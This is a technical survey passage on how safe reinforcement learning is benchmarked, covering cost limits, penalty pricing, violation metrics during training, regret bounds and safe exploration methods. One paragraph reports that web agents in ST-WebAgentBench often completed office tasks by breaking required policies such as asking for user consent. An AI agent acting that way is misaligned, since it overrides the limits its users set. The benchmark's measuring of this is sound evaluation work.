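Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, report normalised reward, cost and cost rate on separate axes instead of giving a single ranking. They set the target cost to zero, which most of the algorithms they tested could hardly reach. Under Safety Gym's first rule, policies that missed this target would all be failures, with no order among them. The separate axes still show that Lagrangian methods were generally the safest, while methods based on CPO kept more of the reward. Readers have to decide how to weigh safety against reward.

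### Requiring evidence of safety

Testers could also use a safety margin, as suggested earlier for Deb's rule, but base its size on how much evidence the test provides. For X and Y, they could require the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval to be below 25. With 128 episodes, the measured average would then have to be below about 22.1. Y would pass only 3% of the time instead of 41%. X would also nearly always fail, even though it is feasible, so "not shown to be safe" would be a fairer label for a failing policy than "unsafe".

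This rule gives researchers a reason to run more test episodes, which shrink the interval and can let a policy near the limit pass.

*CORE-RL* (2026) applies the idea to the probability of failure. It uses the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate from the number of failures and the number of trials. At the paper's 90% confidence level, the bound for a policy with no failures is 11% after 20 episodes and 1.8% after 128, and it takes 230 episodes to get below 1%.

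*CORE-RL* reports separate pass/fail results for the task, for safety and for both together. In its car environment, an agent trained with PPO passed on the task but failed on safety, while a PPO-Lagrangian agent passed on safety but failed on the task. The combined result rejects policies that fail on either, so it would also have prevented the meaningless win on Spider Lift.

### Stating a price

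If people can say how much a violation matters, a benchmark can subtract a penalty for it from the return. Suppose the penalty is p units of return for each unit of cost above the limit. X then scores 2 and Y scores 20 − 0.4p, so they tie at p = 45. On Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian beats FOCOPS only if p is above about 29. In the episodes that Tomilin and colleagues show, the robots reached slightly more than 30 goals, and a typical reward was also slightly above 30. A penalty of 29 therefore treats avoiding one unit of cost as worth nearly a whole episode's reward. That may be right if a unit of cost represents an injury, but it is hard to justify if the unit represents a scratch.

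In the same calculation for the Safety Gym averages, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian tie if removing all of PPO's excess cost is worth 96% of PPO's return. CPO is better if it is worth less, and PPO-Lagrangian is better if it is worth more. On Spider Lift, a value of only 0.21 is enough for P3O to beat the policies that broke the limit despite its tiny reward, so P3O ranks above them under both the strict rule and most plausible values.

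A score can also penalise unreliability. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) selects the best algorithm in two ways, one based on average performance and one that penalises variation between results. Every such score depends on a judgement about what matters, and a benchmark that hides this judgement in a formula is no more neutral than one with a strict limit. It would help to publish the penalty weight at which each pair of algorithms swaps rank. Users who find no such trade-off acceptable can still apply the strict limit.

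### Tasks completed by breaking the rules

Some benchmarks for agents built on language models score each task strictly. *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024) gives web agents 375 office-style tasks together with policies they must follow, such as asking the user for consent before certain actions. Its main score, CuP (completion under policy), counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a policy. The three agents tested completed up to 34% of the tasks, but fewer than two-thirds of those successes counted towards CuP. CuP gives zero both to an agent that finishes a task by breaking a policy and to one that harmlessly gives up, whereas the feasibility-first rule would rank the harmless failure higher. The benchmark also reports a separate risk ratio, which matters because two agents with the same CuP score can do very different amounts of damage.

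## Counting the violations committed while learning

Tests of the final policy leave out the harm done during training. Suppose two algorithms each train a warehouse robot for 1,000 episodes, and both end with a policy whose episodic cost is 20 under a limit of 25. One robot had 20,000 collisions during training and the other had 80,000. The two algorithms would be equally safe under most of the rankings in the previous section, but in a real warehouse the extra 60,000 collisions would matter far more than any result from the final test.

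### What to add up

Researchers count violations during training in several ways. Here J_k is the episodic cost of the policy used in episode k, and d is the limit.

- **Total cost** is the sum of all the J_k.
- **Cost rate** is the total cost divided by the number of environment steps.
- **Signed violation** is the sum of J_k − d, so an episode below the limit offsets one above it.
- **Excess-only violation** is the sum of max(0, J_k − d), so nothing offsets an episode above the limit.
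- **Number of violations** can mean the number of episodes over the limit or the number of unsafe steps. If every unsafe step costs 1, the number of unsafe steps is the same as the total cost.

The table compares three hypothetical training runs of 1,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, with a limit of 25.

| Run | Total cost | Cost rate | Signed violation | Excess-only violation | Episodes over the limit |
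|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: 25 in every episode | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating: 0, 50, 0, 50, … | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 12,500 | 500 |
| Early burst: 160 in the first 100 episodes, then 10 | 25,000 | 0.025 | 0 | 13,500 | 100 |

Total cost, cost rate and signed violation don't distinguish the three runs, but the excess-only count does. By that count, the alternating run exceeds the limit by an average of 12.5 per episode. The early burst ranks last, although it has stopped breaking the limit and the alternating run hasn't. If both runs continued in the same way for another 1,000 episodes, the alternating run's excess would reach 25,000 while the early burst's stayed at 13,500. Because a single figure depends on when the experimenter stops counting, a curve of the excess over time is more informative.

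### The arguments for cost rate

Ray and colleagues chose cost rate for Safety Gym and expected the choice to be controversial. They argue mainly that it corresponds directly to safety outcomes, since a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe things happened. They prefer it to total cost because it allows comparisons between runs of different lengths. They also prefer it to counting only the cost above the limit, because equal amounts of cost typically carry equal risk, whether above or below the limit. Cost rate is also easy to check against the limit. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the average training episode meets the constraint if the cost rate is at most 0.025.

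The argument about equal risk is convincing if each unsafe step does the same harm, such as a scratch. But it conflicts with another of their arguments, that reducing cost below the limit no longer makes a system usefully safer. If so, a run that stays at a cost of 5 is no safer in practice than one that stays at 25, yet its cost rate is one-fifth as high. Counting only the cost above the limit fits the idea of a saturation point better.

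The cost rate helps compare runs of different lengths, but Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a much longer run can average away its bad beginning. The early-burst run has a cost rate of 0.16 after 100 episodes, 0.025 after 1,000 and 0.0115 after 10,000, while its total cost rises from 16,000 to 115,000. Even a low rate can add up to many unsafe steps. Safety Gym trains its simpler robots for 10 million steps, so a run exactly at the limit throughout would include 250,000 unsafe steps, or 2.5 million for the four-legged robot, which trains for 100 million.

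Ray and colleagues also admit that cost rate does not capture oscillation. A run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a run with a constant cost, though they consider the unstable run clearly less desirable. Lagrangian methods are prone to such swings.

### Regret bounds that let violations cancel out

In learning theory, regret is a loss that accumulates over a whole learning run. The excess-only sum is a form of violation regret. Theorists often call it "strong" and the signed sum "weak".

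Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, analysed four algorithms that learn a CMDP without knowing its rewards, costs or transition probabilities. For all four, they proved that both the shortfall in reward and the violation grow roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, K. However, the proofs use different definitions of violation.

Two of the algorithms plan optimistically. Before each episode, they use the data so far to identify which CMDPs are still plausible, then choose a policy as if the most favourable of these were the real one. They therefore treat a policy as feasible if it might be. If the chosen policy violates the constraint, the new data make the same mistake less likely. Efroni and colleagues bound the excess-only violation of these algorithms. The drawback is that they must solve a large linear program before every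 episode.

The other two are Lagrangian methods, which need much less computation. For these, Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed violation, which allows what they call "error cancellations". In the earlier example with policies X and Y, about one update out of five returned the algorithm to Y, which is 0.4 over the limit. The signed violation stays near zero, while the excess-only violation keeps growing by about 0.08 per update.

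Suppose an algorithm's total violation over K episodes is provably at most 100√K. That allows a total of 10,000 after 10,000 episodes, or 1 per episode, and 100,000 after a million episodes, or 0.1 per episode. The limit on the total keeps growing, but the limit on the average shrinks towards zero. If the bound applies to the excess-only sum, it rules out the alternating run beyond 64 episodes, because that run averages 12.5 of excess per episode and its total then exceeds the bound. The same bound on the signed sum never rules out that run.

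An excess-only bound also limits how often large violations can occur, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). If the total excess is at most 10,000, no more than 2,000 episodes can exceed the limit by 5 or more.

These bounds use the expected cost of each policy, not the cost of individual episodes. If the alternating run came from a single policy whose episodes had a cost of 0 or 50 with equal probability, the policy's expected cost would be 25 and its violation regret would be zero. A user who cares about individual episodes needs one of the stricter limits described earlier, such as a limit on the probability that an episode's cost exceeds 25.

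### Removing the oscillation

Müller and colleagues were the first to prove that an efficient Lagrangian method can keep the excess-only violation growing more slowly than the number of episodes. Their method adds two terms to the Lagrangian score. One rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, and the other pulls the multiplier λ slightly towards zero at every update. Together they damp the swings, so the policy settles instead of circling the best one.

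The experiment used a small, randomly generated CMDP with five states, five actions and episodes of five steps, in which reward and constraint conflict. The standard Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran, while the damped version's oscillations died down. Changing the standard method's learning rate changed the frequency of its oscillations but not their size. The standard method still scored better on signed violation, so a benchmark using that measure would have ranked it above the damped version.

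The proven bound is weak because it grows with K^0.93. It allows about 8.5 times as much violation over ten times as many episodes, and halving the average violation it allows per episode would take well over 10,000 times as many episodes. Müller and colleagues report that the method does better in practice than the theory suggests, but they had to choose its settings by experiment. With the settings from the proof, the benefit took many episodes to appear.

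In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) improved the bound to roughly √K, matching the optimistic planners' bound without solving linear programs. Their multiplier λ switches between two values instead of changing gradually. After each episode, the algorithm optimistically estimates the policy's cost. If the estimate is within the limit, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is (L + 1)/ρ, where L is the number of steps in an episode and ρ is the margin by which the safest policy meets the constraint.

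With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, ρ is at most 25, so the high value of λ is at least 40. That is above 36, the value at which X and Y tie, so the algorithm would favour X whenever the penalty is on. But the algorithm takes ρ as an input, and someone who doesn't know the safest policy may not know its margin either. The theory for all these methods also assumes finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't cover the neural-network policies in Safety Gym or CRAX.

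### How long each violation lasts

Two episodes with the same number of unsafe steps can differ in how those steps are spread out. One robot may brush the edge of a hazard zone eight times, while another spends eight steps in a row inside it. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) argue in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* that a prolonged violation is more harmful than a few brief ones. They also think the agent learns less from a prolonged violation about where the boundary is.

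Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) measures the longest unbroken series of unsafe steps in each episode as a fraction of the episode's length. It averages the highest fraction in each batch of episodes over a third of the training run. It can also average only the worst batches, such as the highest 10%. With 50-step episodes, a value of 0.2 corresponds to 10 unsafe steps in a row.

They tested five algorithms with three seeds each. In one task, an agent has to get close to the centre of a forbidden circle without entering it. Episodes last 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5. The table shows the results for the hardest version, where notches in the circle can trap the agent at poor solutions. Three of the algorithms are versions of SAC (soft actor-critic), which learns from stored past experience. SAC-Lagrangian uses a multiplier, SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a smoothed logarithmic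 barrier, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

| Algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 9.00 |
| CPO | 0.11 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

CPO, SAC-LB and WCSAC had the same cost rate, but in the last third of training the longest violations lasted about 10 steps with CPO and 25 or more with the other two. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely than WCSAC. The batch sizes strengthen this conclusion because they put CPO at a disadvantage. CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the longest violation in ten episodes tends to be longer than the longest in one. If 5% of episodes contain a very long violation, a batch of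 ten has a 40% chance of including at least one.

However, CPO's final policy broke the limit and WCSAC's didn't, so WCSAC is the better choice here for a user who trains in a simulator and deploys only the final policy.

TRPO-Lagrangian shows how a low EMCC can mislead. It learned to drive straight through the forbidden circle, which takes nine steps, and then did so episode after episode. Nine steps out of 50 is 0.18, so its EMCC is the lowest in the table, although its cost rate and final cost are the highest. Eckel and colleagues advise reading EMCC together with the cost curve. If both are stable and the cost is over the limit, the agent has stopped exploring and settled on an unsafe policy.

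Whether long violations are worse also depends on the type of harm. If a motor overheats in a hot zone, ten seconds in a row do more damage than ten separate visits of one second each. If the damage happens on entry, as when a robot knocks into a shelf, the ten visits are worse. EMCC also counts only the longest violation, so an episode with four ten-step violations scores the same as an episode with one.

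On a task with a hopping robot, falling over ends the episode early and keeps its total cost low. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episodic costs than SAC-LB, partly because its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76, because EMCC accounts for episode length. Cost rate also does so, by measuring cost per step. Over the whole run, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate was 0.17 and SAC-LB's was 0.73, so the early EMCC comparison would be a poor guide to the total harm.

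### More return for more violations

An algorithm that tolerates more violations during training can sometimes find a better policy. Eckel and colleagues found this trade-off on a Safety-Gymnasium navigation task, with 10 million training steps and a limit of 25, but they also found that some algorithms committed more violations than others and still learned worse policies.

| Algorithm | Final return | Cost rate | Final cost |
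|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | −0.36 | 0.01 | 42.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | −1.57 | 0.05 | 27.07 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.73 | 0.06 | 57.07 |
| SAC-LB | 26.41 | 0.06 | 64.6 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 0.16 | 42.03 |

SAC-LB's return was almost 27 higher than CPO's, but it also committed more violations during training, about 600,000 compared with about 100,000 if each unsafe step is scored as 1. WCSAC had by far the most violations and the lowest return, so it ranks last however the two measures are weighted.

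All five final policies exceeded the cost limit, but their final costs are very uncertain because they come from only ten test episodes per seed. CPO's average cost was 42.6 over all its test episodes and exactly twice as high, 85.2, over the worst half, so the other half must have had zero cost.

Ray and colleagues argued that algorithms without a memory of past experience can't reduce violations much, because they have to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from them. They recommended looking at algorithms with memory, which the three SAC variants have. On this task, all three had higher cost rates than CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which have no memory, so memory may still help but clearly isn't enough by itself.

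One algorithm can commit fewer violations than another without having a lower return. On the six Safety Gym environments with the simplest robot, TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian had almost the same cost rate (0.274 and 0.278), but TRPO-Lagrangian had a normalised return of 0.565 and PPO-Lagrangian 0.348.

### What learning without violations requires

As the first section explained, an agent can't rule out violations while it learns unless it has some prior knowledge, so a promise of zero violations is only as reliable as that knowledge.

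SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a Bayesian optimisation method that tries to avoid any unsafe tests. It starts with at least one setting known to be safe and infers which others must also be safe from an assumption about how quickly the constraint can change between settings. It then tests the most uncertain of the safe settings that might be the best or might help show that more settings are safe.

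The machine from an earlier section may run at 10 to 20 or 40 to 50 revolutions per minute (rpm) but vibrates too much in between. Suppose the vibration limit is 6, a setting of 15 is known to be safe, and the vibration changes by at most 0.5 per rpm. A test at 15 shows a vibration of at most 4. The vibration therefore can't exceed 6 within 4 rpm of that setting, so every setting from 11 to 19 is safe. If a test at 19 then shows a vibration of at most 5.6, the safe range extends to 19.8.

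SafeOpt can continue like this almost up to 20, but it can never certify the settings from 40 to 50, which include the cheapest one, 45, because every chain of safe tests ends at the gap. The method may also run unsafe tests if the assumed rate of change is wrong. For instance, if the true maximum were 1 per rpm, the vibration at 19 could be as high as 8.

A backup controller is another common form of prior knowledge. Before each action, a monitor checks whether the backup controller could still bring the robot to safety after that action, and hands over control if it couldn't. Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre per second, needs 0.25 metres to stop and is 0.3 metres from a wall. If it would cover 0.1 metres before its next decision, it would then be only 0.2 metres from the wall and unable to stop in time, so the backup controller has to brake now. This prevents collisions only if the assumed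 stopping distance is correct for that floor.

Efroni and colleagues describe a related approach, conservative exploration, in which the agent starts with a baseline policy and must never do much worse than that policy. The agent first follows the baseline to build up a reserve, then uses the reserve to experiment. They say these methods have strong guarantees but perform poorly in practice because they are too cautious.

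Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026), in *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accept a small chance of violation instead. Their algorithm, KBSE, learns a barrier function B alongside the policy. The function gives each state a number, which is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state. If B rises by no more than c per step on average, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is at most

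(η + cT) / ν.

With η = 1, ν = 100 and c = 0.01, the bound is 3% for 200 steps and 11% for 1,000. When the learned barrier indicates that an action is unsafe, the algorithm replaces it with a safer one.

KBSE requires a specification of which states are unsafe, but not a model of the robot's movements. It also assumes that the movements are regular enough for data from one state to be informative about similar states. Because it learns the barrier from exploration, its guarantees are weakest at the beginning and improve with more data. Majumdar and colleagues report that it achieved higher rewards and lower safety costs than popular safe learning algorithms on several simulated control tasks.

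| Approach | Prior knowledge | Promise during learning |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning | Some feasible policy exists | Excess-only violation grows roughly with √K |
| SafeOpt | A safe setting and how quickly the constraint can change | No unsafe tests, with high probability |
| Backup controller | A controller and the situations it can recover from | No unsafe states, if that knowledge is correct |
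| KBSE | Which states are unsafe, and regular movements | A limited probability of reaching an unsafe state |

### Spending a violation budget

Many violations are tolerable in small amounts. Violation-aware Bayesian optimisation, which Wenjie Xu and co-workers proposed in 2021 for tuning control systems, sets a budget for violations during the search. It allows a risky test if the resulting violation is likely to fit within the remaining budget. Ordinary constrained Bayesian optimisation does not limit these violations, while SafeOpt tries to avoid them all.

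Suppose the owner of the vibrating machine allows a total of 10 units of excess vibration during the search. The program may then test 30 rpm if it expects an excess of no more than 4 units, but not if the excess could be 12. Two tests in the gap, with excesses of 3 and 2 units, might show that the vibration is falling again and lead the program to 45 rpm. If each unit of excess causes 50 euros of wear and the new setting saves 100 euros a day, the savings cover the 250 euros of damage in two and a half days. But if a single excess could shatter the machine, the budget should be zero and SafeOpt's caution is justified.

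A budget also changes how to compare algorithms. If two methods have the same budget, the one that finds the better setting has done better, even if it used more of the budget. Ranking them by total violation would instead favour the method that used less.

### When algorithms start with different knowledge

Suppose one algorithm starts from a safe controller and commits no violations, while another starts without one and commits 3,000. This comparison doesn't show which algorithm learns more safely, because the second might commit only 50 if it also started from the controller. Most of the difference would then be due to the controller. A fair test would give the controller to both algorithms or to neither.

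Acquiring the knowledge may also have caused violations. If engineers found the safe controller through trial and error on the same robot and caused 4,000 violations in the process, the "zero-violation" result involved more violations in total than the other algorithm's 3,000. The controller might still be worth developing if many later projects can use it.

Pretraining raises the same question. Tomilin and colleagues found in 2026 that training on easier versions of a task first, or transferring safe behaviour from another task, helped on some of CRAX's hardest tasks. An agent trained this way may commit fewer violations on the hard version after already committing some on the easier one.

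Violations during tuning are even easier to overlook. Müller and colleagues tried six settings for each algorithm and reported the best, which is normal and harmless in a simulation. On a real robot, all six runs would do damage. If each run included 10,000 unsafe steps, the published result would count only 10,000 of the robot's 60,000.

### Practice in a simulator

Ray and colleagues say that violations are usually not a concern when all training takes place in a simulator. Safety Gym counts them anyway because they stand in for real-world violations. It is meant to prepare for a time when simulators are no longer good enough and agents have to learn directly in the real world.

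The same count is misleading when the simulator is used only for practice. Suppose one method takes 300,000 unsafe steps in a simulator and 20 more while adapting to a real robot. Another learns entirely on the real robot and takes 2,000 unsafe steps. Adding up all unsafe steps ranks the second method far ahead, although it took 100 times as many on the real robot. Reports should therefore give simulated and real violations separately.

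The length of a training run is a good clue to whether it makes more sense to count violations during training or after deployment. CRAX trains every policy for 500 million steps. At 20 decisions per second, a real robot would need about 290 days of continuous operation to take that many steps, and at a cost rate of 0.025, 12.5 million of them would be unsafe. An engineer would almost certainly train such an algorithm in a simulator, so the most important number is how many violations the policy commits once it moves to the real robot.
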